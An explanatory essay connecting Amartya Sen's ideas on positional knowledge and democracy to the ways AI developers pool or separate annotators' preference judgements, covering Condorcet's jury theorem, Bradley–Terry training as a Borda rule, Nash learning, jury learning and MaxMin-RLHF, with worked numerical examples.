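The mortality figures made Sen's task easier than it would often be. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to die young, so he could show that something was wrong without first settling an argument about values. He says a similar analysis applies to richer countries, where the inequalities concern housework, childcare and careers. A woman there might know exactly how many hours she and her husband work and how other couples divide the chores, and still think her share is right. More statistics would not show that she is mistaken, so her critics would have to argue with her about what is fair.

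### Democracy as a way of gathering information

In *Sen, Ethics, and Democracy* (2003), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops Sen's idea into an account of what democracy is for. She analyses democracy as a set of institutions meant to use positional information intelligently for shared ends. Besides voting, citizens need to tell one another about problems that others can't see from their own positions.

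Sen's example of famine shows why voting may not be enough. Dumitru puts the share of people affected at less than 5 per cent. If everyone voted based only on their own circumstances, the hungry would lose. They have a much better chance if everyone else hears about the famine and wants to stop it.

Public discussion can also change the judgements of people who are badly off. Women who think it normal to get less healthcare than men have little reason to demand more. Anderson, whom Dumitru quotes, writes that it takes "a vivid awareness of the feasibility of alternatives" to make people dissatisfied with chronic deprivation. If the government responded to demands for better treatment, women might stop seeing the lack of healthcare as normal and adapting their wishes to it.

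This account of democracy gives Anderson a reason to reserve some political offices for women. Suppose the women of a village fetch the water and its council is all men. The councillors may want a good water supply and still not know which wells are dry by noon, or how long the walk to the next one takes. A woman who has done the work can tell them. The argument does not depend on women all wanting the same things, or on a female councillor promoting only women's interests. Anderson prefers to treat gendered positions as a source of knowledge rather than a basis for group loyalty. Dumitru explains that Anderson thinks people who try to combine their views on the basis of shared ethnicity, race or gender remain parochial, whereas sympathy and respect can extend to anyone.

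Anderson's argument depends on other officials listening. *Who Actually Governs*, a study of local government in rural India, starts from the hypothesis that women in reserved seats have less voice in decisions than their colleagues after they are elected. It notes that earlier researchers had found positive effects of quotas, but that many people suspect such women of acting as proxies for male relatives or traditional elites. If the hypothesis is right, a council could fill its reserved seats and still not get the information that, in her view, the seats are meant to provide.

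### Whether disadvantage helps people to see

Feminist standpoint theorists hold that people in marginalised positions can see some things better than people in dominant ones. In a 1993 work that Dumitru quotes, the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that a person's social situation "enables and sets limits on what one can know". She proposed starting research from the lives of people at the bottom of society, and expected this to give less distorted accounts of men's lives and the whole social order, as well as of women's lives.

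Harding and Sen agree that knowledge starts from particular positions and that giving up on a view from nowhere need not lead to relativism. Dumitru thinks they reach basically the same conclusions. But Sen's rural women seem to be a counterexample to the standpoint theorists' claim. The inequality harmed these women, yet they reported less of it than an outsider could find in the mortality tables.

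A disadvantaged person may be well placed to see how a social arrangement works but badly placed to see how it compares with others. A woman who cooks and cleans for a household knows how much work it takes, which the people she serves may never have noticed. But she can't tell from inside the house whether women in her state die younger than men, or what a woman with the same illness would expect from a doctor in Kerala.

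Harding also proposed beginning research from women's lives, which does not mean accepting whatever women say about them. Sen's inquiry could count as an example, since it began with the rural women's puzzling answers and ended with an explanation of how families in general hide inequality. Many standpoint theorists add that being oppressed does not automatically give people a standpoint. They have to achieve it by reflecting on their situation, usually with others. If so, questionnaires filled in by women who never had the chance to reflect in this way do not refute the theory. But the theorists then need a way to distinguish women who have reflected from women who have simply adopted the theorists' opinion.

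### Who takes part and which views count

Dumitru objects that Anderson's account of democracy applies only within a state's borders. In her work on equality, Anderson argues that citizens of a democratic state should be able to function as equals, but for the world as a whole she asks only that people be able to function as human beings. Dumitru sees no good reason for this difference. A country could give all its citizens equal standing and still ignore people far away, so a trans-positional view would require global deliberation.

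This criticism applies more to Anderson's theory of equality than to her 2003 account of democracy. Dumitru recognises that the 2003 account appeals to sympathy and respect, which can apply worldwide, and that nothing in Anderson's theory of equality prevents her from extending it to the whole world. A country can also learn from foreigners without giving them a vote. Baujard and Gilardone report that Sen favours hearing from outsiders because they may see local assumptions more clearly and because they may suffer from local decisions. The first reason requires only that people listen to outsiders, but the second is a better argument for giving them some say, and Dumitru's objection has more force there.

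Dumitru also makes outside opinion seem more necessary than Sen does. On Dumitru's reading, anyone who lived in a society that treated women as second-class, and had the same information as others there, would believe that women were worth less. But on Sen's account, people who live there can reject that belief without help from abroad.

Argenton and Rossi raise a different objection in *A Pluralist Critique of Sen's Constructive Argument for Democracy*. They accuse Sen of a "moralistic and pro-liberal bias" in his account of which preferences belong in democratic deliberation. Sen claims to respect the variety of people's values, but they think this account does not. They find the same fault in deliberative democracy more generally, and trace it to the hope of basing political legitimacy on a moralised consensus.

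According to Baujard and Gilardone, Sen considers three kinds of view an inappropriate basis for justice: illusions due to limited information, preferences that people have adapted to poor prospects, and parochial values that a community has never properly scrutinised. A religious traditionalist might fairly ask who decides that her values are parochial and a liberal's are not.

Baujard and Gilardone would reply that people revise their own views during public reasoning, so nobody has to screen those views beforehand. Sen accepts even a bare expression of discontent, as long as someone then investigates whether it has reasonable grounds. *Social choice and individual capabilities* defends him more cautiously, arguing that his writings on public reasoning let him deal with adapted preferences "to some degree". Stemplowska (2014), in *Sen's Modest Justice*, disagrees with some of Sen's criticisms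 of other theorists but finds that his approach respects much of the disagreement about justice.

These replies work well for the women in the questionnaires, who could learn about the mortality figures and draw their own conclusions, but less well for the woman who knows all the relevant facts and still defends the traditional division of chores. If Sen's public reasoners dismissed her view as parochial because it was not liberal, Argenton and Rossi would be right about the bias. If they accepted it as reasonable from her position, they might have to conclude that no combined view exists, a possibility Sen allowed for.

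## The case for pooling all judgements into one label

Sen wanted anyone who combines views from different positions to give some of them more weight than others. Pooling skips this step, whether the developer keeps a majority label for each item or trains on every answer. There are good statistical and moral reasons to skip it, even though doing so may look like avoiding the problem.

### How errors cancel out

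Suppose that each item has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each annotator finds the correct one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A developer who asks one annotator about each item will record the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. With a majority of five annotators, this falls to about 16 per cent, which is the chance that at least three of the five make a mistake:

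10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The developer's chance of recording a wrong answer falls to about 8 per cent if it takes the majority answer of eleven annotators, and to almost zero with a hundred and one.

The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. It holds only if each person is right more often than wrong. If annotators were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators would make it less accurate still. The errors also have to be independent. If people all think that the sun and moon are the same size because they all look from Earth, adding more of their votes will not correct the error.

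A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. Their example was doctors who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree. The method can start with the majority's answers as a guess at the truth, then calculate how often each person departs from that guess. It uses these error rates to make a better guess, giving more weight to the answers of more reliable people, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

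Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 95 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent. The first calls a response harmful and the other two call it harmless. If both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that the response is harmful are (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the developer would overrule the majority. The method gives annotators unequal weights, but the developer needs only their record of answers to calculate them.

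### An equal say for each annotator

Simple pooling also has moral appeal because it counts each annotator's answer once, whoever they are. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any single voter break a tie. Any other rule violates at least one of these conditions, and a developer who gives a group extra weight no longer treats all voters alike.

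Keeping groups separate would also require the developer to sort people into them. For the tradeswoman who marked down the reply about becoming an electrician, the developer would have to decide whether she counts as a woman, a building worker or both, and she might not want to represent any group. Sen himself complained that cultural relativists group people too coarsely. With pooling, nobody has to choose categories or ask annotators for sensitive personal details.

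Finally, a model that many people use needs a default for users who have said nothing about themselves, even if it adapts to those who have. When the developer has no reason to think that such a user belongs to one group rather than another, an answer based on everyone's judgements seems a sensible starting point.

### When the minority is not mistaken

The statistical argument is based on the assumption that when annotators disagree, some of them have made a mistake. The same assumption is built into the Bradley–Terry model as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets it, where each response has one fixed true value and differences between annotators are bias.

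Suppose instead that 30 per cent of annotators hold a considered view that differs from everyone else's. The arithmetic is the same. A single annotator per item records the minority's answer 30 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five about 16 per cent and a majority vote among eleven about 8 per cent. This decline reduces error when the minority's answer is a mistake, but here it means that the more annotators the developer pays to label each item, the less often the minority's considered view appears in the data.

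The Dawid–Skene method can make this worse. Suppose two groups answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and the smaller group disagrees with the larger one on 30 per cent of them. The method starts from the majority's answers, which are the larger group's, so it estimates that the larger group makes no mistakes and that everyone in the smaller group is wrong 30 per cent of the time. When it reweights the answers, the smaller group counts for even less than it did in a simple majority vote. The answers alone can't show whether the smaller group was careless or had noticed something the others missed.

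Some disagreement is error, or close to it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found that annotators in two public safety datasets often chose arbitrarily when the principles they should apply conflicted or gave no clear answer. A developer would be right to average out such choices. But Buyl and colleagues also warn that relying on a single correct label risks privileging some views over others. So the jury theorem gives a good reason to pool answers about whether a response quotes a statute correctly, but much less reason to pool answers about whether the response demeans someone, unless the developer has already found out why people disagree.

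The argument from equality does not depend on there being a correct answer, since people can vote on matters where nobody is mistaken. But May's theorem covers only two options. With three or more, many rules count every annotator equally, and they can pick different winners.

### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

A developer who trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons is using one of these rules. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as the Borda rule does, by their average share of wins against the others. Their proof covers hidden context, their term for any influence on annotators' choices that the reward model has no information about, such as an annotator's identity. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929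 paper on tournament results.

The proof is short. Let P(a over b) now stand for the share of annotators who actually preferred response a to response b, with r(a) still the score of a. Suppose that every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons. Training keeps adjusting r(a) until no small change would improve the fit. Setting the derivative of the total penalty to zero shows that, at this point,

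sum of P(a over c) = sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(c)]))

where both sums run over every other response c. The left side adds up the shares of comparisons that a actually won, and the right side adds up the shares that the scores predict. Training therefore makes each response's predicted average match its actual average, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

If response a has a higher score than response b, the formula predicts that a will do better than b against any third response and will win more than half of its comparisons with b. So a has the higher predicted average win share and, since predicted and actual averages are equal, the higher actual average too. The scores therefore put the responses in the same order as their average win shares.

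If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority label, the same proof gives a different rule. A response that 60 per cent of annotators prefer to a rival now counts as winning every comparison with that rival. Its average win share becomes the fraction of rivals it beats by majority, and ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues recommend this change in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) because it guarantees first place to any response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

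These rules give different results for the contested prompt with responses x, y and z. The sixty annotators in group A ranked the responses x, y, z, and the forty in group B ranked them y, z, x.

| Response | Preferred to x by | Preferred to y by | Preferred to z by | Average win share | Majority contests won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 2 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1 |
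| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

Majority labels rank x first, but the raw comparisons rank y first. Solving the equations for the raw comparisons puts y about 0.31 points above x, and x about 1.24 points above z. These scores predict that 58 per cent of annotators prefer y to x, although only 40 per cent do. The number β scales the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β was 0.1 and the starting model gave x and y equally often, the trained model would give y about 21 times as often as x.

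Either result is defensible. A good reason to choose x is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. But 40 per cent of the annotators rank x last, while nobody ranks y last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours a broadly acceptable response over the first choice of a narrower majority. Pooling therefore need not let the larger group win every time, which some critics fear it will. In this example, training on the raw comparisons helps the smaller group, while training on majority labels hurts it.

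Critics usually complain that the Borda rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that some models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the statistics of their training, as well as deliberate safety work. This is a theoretical prediction, and other parts of training could also make a model bland.

### When each comparison has one label

Xiao and colleagues ask why models trained with Bradley–Terry work so well when this training can reject a response that a majority prefers to every other. They answer that in practice, usually no more than one annotator labels each comparison. Every pair is then recorded as a clear win for one response, as it would be after a majority vote, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. If one response beats all the others in the recorded labels, it gets the highest score.

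The labels used in training may not match what most annotators think. Suppose a developer sends each of the three pairs to one annotator, chosen at random from the hundred. The response that a majority prefers, x, has only a 36 per cent chance of winning both of its comparisons, since each has a 60 per cent chance of going to somebody in group A. Response y has a 40 per cent chance of winning both of its own. The other 24 per cent of the time, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so all three tie.

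A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a dataset contained a thousand versions of this prompt, each labelled once, the reward model might be unable to distinguish between them. It would then fit the overall split, in which about 60 per cent of the labels favour x over y, and the result would again be close to the Borda rule. A developer who collects one label per comparison may therefore be using either rule, depending on how finely the reward model distinguishes between prompts.

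### How recruitment and strategy change the winner

In the example, the rule used for raw comparisons would choose x instead of y if group A were larger. Let a be group A's share of the annotators. Response x wins a fraction a of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is a. Response y wins a fraction 1 − a of its comparisons with x and all of its comparisons with z, so its average win rate is (2 − a)/2. Response x has the higher average when a is more than two thirds. With 67 annotators from group A and 33 from group B, x would come first by 0.670 to 0.665.

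A developer could therefore change the model's answer by replacing seven of the hundred annotators, without anyone changing their mind. With majority labels, the answer changes when the share of annotators who favour it crosses one half, so it also depends on who is recruited. Counting each annotator once is fair to the annotators, but it makes the outcome fair to users only if the annotators resemble them in whatever ways affect their judgements.

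Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that asks its customers to rate a college admissions chatbot. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Training on the customers' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but leaves some poorer students without information they need to afford college.

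Annotators can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda rule. If 21 of the 60 people in group A pretended to prefer z to y, the average for y would fall from 0.70 to 0.595 and x would win with 0.60. Paid annotators who see a few responses at a time and don't know how others have voted would find this hard to coordinate. The risk is greater when developers collect feedback from the public on a topic that an organised group cares about.

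### Near-duplicate responses

Response z cannot win under either rule, but it affects which other response wins. Without z, x would beat y by 60 to 40. With z included, raw pooling also counts the comparison between y and z, which y wins unanimously, and this puts y ahead of x. The result therefore depends on which responses the developer generates, and language models often generate several versions of the same answer.

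Suppose the model produces three paraphrases of y, and annotators are evenly split between the four versions. Each version of y now wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with x, 50 per cent with each of the other three versions, and 100 per cent with z, for an average of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58. The average for x is still 0.60, so including the paraphrases has moved x ahead of y into first place.

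Halpern and colleagues describe a fix proposed by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close alternatives. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so four paraphrases would share roughly the weight of one answer. Adding another paraphrase then has little effect on the scores, provided people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses. But the developer has to choose how to measure similarity, and two replies that differ by a single word may count as duplicates even though the difference is important to the people that word describes.

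### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that training can give each response any score. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the responses, so that it can also score new ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training can then score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

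Their counterexample has six responses and two features, say frankness and warmth. Response a has 2 units of frankness and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has none. The other three are near-copies of these with slightly less frankness, and the copy of c also has slightly more warmth. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators like both qualities but care mostly about warmth, so they rank a above b and b above c. The other 40 per cent dislike frankness and don't care about warmth, so they rank the three in reverse. Everyone prefers the copy of c to c, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less frank.

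In the training data, 60 per cent prefer a to b, which differ only in frankness. The same percentage prefer b to c, although b is both warmer and franker than c. Since the extra warmth did not increase the majority, the best-fitting weight is close to zero for warmth and about 0.27 for frankness. The copy of c is less frank than c, so it scores lower. The developer has overruled a unanimous preference because the comparisons recorded how many people preferred each response but not how much they cared about warmth.

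Taking majority labels first does not solve this. Ge and colleagues proved that, with this kind of reward model, any rule based only on which response wins each majority contest can violate a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that avoids the problem by considering only the rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. It fills each place in turn with the available response that has won the most majority contests.

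They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. Large reward models have far more than two features and usually learn the features as well as the weights, so this small example does not show how often the failure happens. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. Their paper, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treats written principles such as helpfulness as the voters, so a response could do better than another on every principle and still get the lower score.

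### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfectly flexible reward model can't recover how strongly people feel from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that compare response b with response a, which everyone values at 0. In the first population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer b and half prefer a. A method that uses only the comparisons must therefore rank the responses the same way for both populations, and that ranking will not match the average values in at least one of them.

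They also show that pooling does work when people's valuations vary around the average in the same random way for every response. Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their average value. The jury theorem works well in much the same situation. Problems arise when some responses divide people more than others, as the information about the Pell Grant does.

The problem remains even when the majority and the average favour the same response. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second response is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the rest, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first response has by far the highest average and wins both of its majority contests. Training on raw comparisons still ranks the second response first, for the same reason that it ranks y above x. The compromise may therefore leave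 people much worse off overall, although those who value the first response at 0 would prefer it.

Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how large this loss can be. The results assume that each annotator values responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula, where a higher η means the annotator more reliably picks the response they value more. When η is large, in some populations the best response has an average value about η times that of the response the standard method chooses. This ratio never exceeds some fixed multiple of η².

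More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another. An annotator who doesn't always choose the better response might choose it 55 per cent of the time when it is slightly better and 95 per cent of the time when it is far better, so the rates show the strength of her preference. If she always chooses the better response, her answers look the same in both cases. The guarantee describes the worst possible population, and typical losses could be much smaller.

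### Averaged ratings and soft labels

A developer can respond to these problems without sorting annotators into groups. Since comparisons don't show how strong annotators' preferences are, the most direct solution is to ask for ratings. *Diverging Preferences* describes reward models trained to predict annotators' scores from 1 to 5, penalised by the square of the error. Predicting the mean rating minimises this penalty, so training recovers an average that can't be determined from comparisons.

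Suppose that, in the example, group A rates x, y and z at 5, 4 and 1, while group B rates them at 1, 5 and 4. The averages are 3.4 for x, 4.4 for y and 2.2 for z, so y wins. If group A rated y at 2 and group B rated x at 3, each group's ranking would stay the same, but x would win by 4.2 to 3.2. Ratings can therefore distinguish cases in which the comparisons are identical.

Numerical ratings can be meaningfully pooled only if the numbers mean the same thing to different people. One annotator may give a 5 to any acceptable response, while another gives it only to the best ones. People who feel strongly, or pretend to, also have more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences more weight would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

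A developer can also use soft labels. Instead of recording that x beat y, the developer records that 60 per cent of annotators preferred x and trains the model to predict that share. The model can then predict, for example, that 40 per cent of people would call a comment harmful, and the developer can treat that comment differently from one that nobody minds. Soft labels make little difference to how the model ranks responses, though, because putting the shares into the Bradley–Terry formula is equivalent to training on all the individual comparisons. The ranking therefore still follows the Borda rule and favours y.

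Siththaranjan and colleagues went further by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1 per cent of the time. For a version of the new model that scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, the figure was 13.4 per cent. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

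This shows that a developer can detect some disagreement without recording who the annotators are. But the conflict in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, and the experiment did not test whether the method can find disagreements between people in different social positions. Scoring by the bottom of the range is cautious, which makes sense for jailbreaks, but on a contested moral question it could lead a model to avoid any response that a minority strongly dislikes, even if most people have good reason to want it.

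### Nash learning from human feedback

The most ambitious proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It trains a language model directly on the shares of annotators who prefer one response to another. It treats training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt, and the model whose answer a randomly chosen annotator would prefer wins. The developer looks for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Such a model always exists if it can choose between responses at random.

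If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, Nash learning gives that response every time. For x, y and z, the result is therefore x, as with majority labels. Adding exact copies of a response makes no difference, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. They also report that Nash learning reduces the worst-case loss in average value to about η/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each annotator contributes one comparison.

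Nash learning differs most from the Copeland rule when majority preferences form a circle, as they did for the farmer, the shopkeeper and the nurse. Each clinic site won one contest, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes randomising in such cases, which here would mean giving each site a one in three chance. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with only three annotators, a circle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one response may still beat all the others even if there is a circle lower down, so many prompts may not need a lottery.

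Randomising between answers means the developer doesn't have to pretend that the annotators agreed. A village with one clinic to build has to choose one site, but a model answers the same question many times and can give each answer to some of the people who ask. This may suit a request for a poem, but it is harder to defend when two people ask whether a joke about immigrants is acceptable and get opposite answers at random.

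## The case for keeping each group's judgements separate

A lottery between answers ignores who prefers which answer, which the developer could have found out. People who want to keep groups' judgements separate think developers should record this and wait to combine the judgements until they know who will use the model and for what.

Their main complaint about pooled labels is that nobody can question them later. Suppose a dataset records only that a joke about immigrants is acceptable. A developer can't check whether any immigrants agreed, give their judgements more weight, or reuse the data for a model whose users are mostly immigrants. With the separate judgements, the developer could do all of this and still calculate a majority label or an average win share. Xu and colleagues compare this to courts, which have to issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions. They want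 developers to preserve disagreement for its own sake, not only because it can improve a model.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) add in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult and a different set of three annotators judges each post. If two of the first three find the insult offensive but only one of the second three does, the dataset will label the first post as hate speech and the second as harmless. A model can't learn from the posts why the labels differ, because the difference comes from who judged each post.

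Applying Sen's test to annotators would also require separate records, because a pooled label doesn't show who was in which position.

### Collecting judgements by group

Xu and colleagues liken building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. The developer first defines the population the model should serve, then sets a recruitment quota for each group in it. Quotas matter most for small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random sample would need about 1,250 people to include 25 of its members. With a quota, the developer can recruit the 25 directly and correct for the imbalance later. Suppose a developer recruits 50 people from each of groups A and B, but 60 per cent of users belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. To estimate what all users think, the developer weights each group A judgement by 1.2 and each group B judgement by 0.8.

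All the groups have to judge the same items. Otherwise, if group B calls half of its items harmful and group A only a third, group B may have stricter standards, or the developer may have sent it more harmful items by chance.

The developer also has to decide what to ask annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a set of rules. To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the first group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. The third group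 got the same question as the second but only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. People with detailed guidelines agreed far more than the others because they had learned to apply the same rules. They were assigned at random, so there is no reason to think their values were more alike. People with the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their own views, so a definition alone didn't stop them from relying on their own judgement.

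A developer who wants to compare the values of different groups needs descriptive annotation, because if everyone applies the same guidelines, most of the differences between groups may disappear from the data even though the people still disagree. Prescriptive annotation suits a company that has already chosen a policy and wants a model to apply it consistently. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. With descriptive annotation, there are no guidelines for checking whether an unusual answer is a considered view or a mistake.

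Finally, the developer releases each annotator's judgements under an anonymous number. To group the annotators, the developer also needs to ask them a few questions about themselves when they start.

### What separate judgements cost

The number of judgements a developer needs is the number of items times the number of groups times the number of annotators per group who judge each item. Labelling 10,000 comparisons once each takes 10,000 judgements, while having 25 annotators from each of four groups label every comparison takes a million. At a dollar per judgement, the low end of Lambert's estimate for human comparisons, the cost rises from $10,000 to $1 million.

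Even 25 annotators give only a rough idea of what a group thinks. If a large group is evenly split, the share who favour one response in a random sample of 25 will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so the developer couldn't reliably tell this group from one that was split 60 to 40. Reducing the typical error to 5 points takes 100 annotators per group, or four million judgements in total. Röttger and colleagues say that capturing a representative range of views on each item requires dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators. One project they cite collected judgements from 641 people, but on only 15 examples.

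Combining characteristics requires even more annotators. Two genders, three social classes and four regions make 24 groups, so 25 annotators per group means 600 per item.

A developer could save money by asking a few people about every item and sending only the contested ones to a full panel, but this could miss objections from small groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the annotators, a random first round of five has a 77 per cent chance of including none of its members. An objection that only they would raise would then usually go unnoticed. Including someone from every group in the first round would help, though one person may not share her group's usual view.

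The other way to save money is to collect fewer judgements and train a model to predict the missing ones.

### One output for each annotator

Davani and colleagues built an early system of this kind for classifying text. In their best version, a language model turned each post into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator used those numbers to predict that annotator's label. During training, each post adjusted the shared language model and the output layers of only the annotators who had labelled it. The system could then predict how each annotator would label a new post, and the developer could combine these predictions or keep them separate.

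They tested the system on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. The majority vote of the system's 18 predictions scored 59.5 against the annotators' actual majority label, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained directly on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator gave only 53.5, presumably because each model learned only from the posts one person had labelled, and took 158 minutes instead of 22.

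The spread of the 18 predictions also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A moderation service could use the spread to send contested posts to a human.

The system worked less well when people had labelled few items. In a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, 29 had given fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data and six fewer than 100. The system beat the ordinary model on only two of the six emotions. After the researchers removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. This fix is awkward for a method meant to preserve minority views, because the people it removes may include the only members of a small group.

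### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a system that can work with much less data from each person. Its developer decides who should judge a comment by specifying a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, then reports the median jury's verdict and how often juries reached other verdicts.

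The researchers trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had each rated about 31 comments on average, too few to learn much about any one person. The system therefore combined information about the text, the annotator's groups, and the annotator's own past ratings. When someone had rated few similar comments, it could draw on the ratings of others in the same groups, while still allowing that person's ratings to differ from theirs.

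Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave the same prediction for everyone. An error of 0.62 can still change a juror's vote, because the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic. Averaging over many juries reduces the effect of scattered errors, but the researchers acknowledge that it helps less when a systematic error affects most jurors.

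When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset would have supplied. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The developer can vary the jury with the topic, for example by adding more women when a comment concerns women's rights. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the developer's choice of jury.

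The developer still needs a reason for choosing one jury over another. The jurors' predicted ratings are also pooled at the end, so if two jurors recognise a coded insult and the other ten don't, the ten will usually decide the verdict.

### Training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) kept groups' preferences separate when training language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if a group's preferences differ from those of other groups, a single reward model must fall short of them by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the difference widens and as the group's share of the annotators falls.

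Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose training one reward model for each group. At each step of the language model's training, the developer calculates the average score each reward model gives to the language model's answers, then adjusts the language model to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This is a max-min objective, which aims to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory and cite Sen's work on that subject. Applying the rule to language models is their idea, and it doesn't follow from Sen's argument about positions.

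For the contested prompt, suppose the developer has somehow measured how much each group values each response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Value to A | Value to B | Lower value | Average with 60 from A and 40 from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| y | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| z | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |

A separate model for each group would give response x to group A and response y to group B. If everyone has to get the same response, the max-min objective selects y, because the group that is less satisfied with y still values it at 0.8.

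With the max-min objective, y wins however many annotators come from each group, even if 99 come from group A and one from group B. Under the other methods, x wins if group A's share exceeds a half with majority labels, two thirds with Bradley–Terry training on the raw comparisons, or five sixths when the values in the table are averaged. Ignoring the shares is reassuring if they only reflect who happened to be hired, but more troubling if they match the users, because a group making up one percent of users could then decide what everyone gets.

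A model that can vary its answers can do slightly better than always giving y. If it gives x one time in six and y the rest of the time, group A's average value is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.8, or about 0.83. Group B's is 5/6 × 1, which is the same. No other mixture gives the less satisfied group a higher average.

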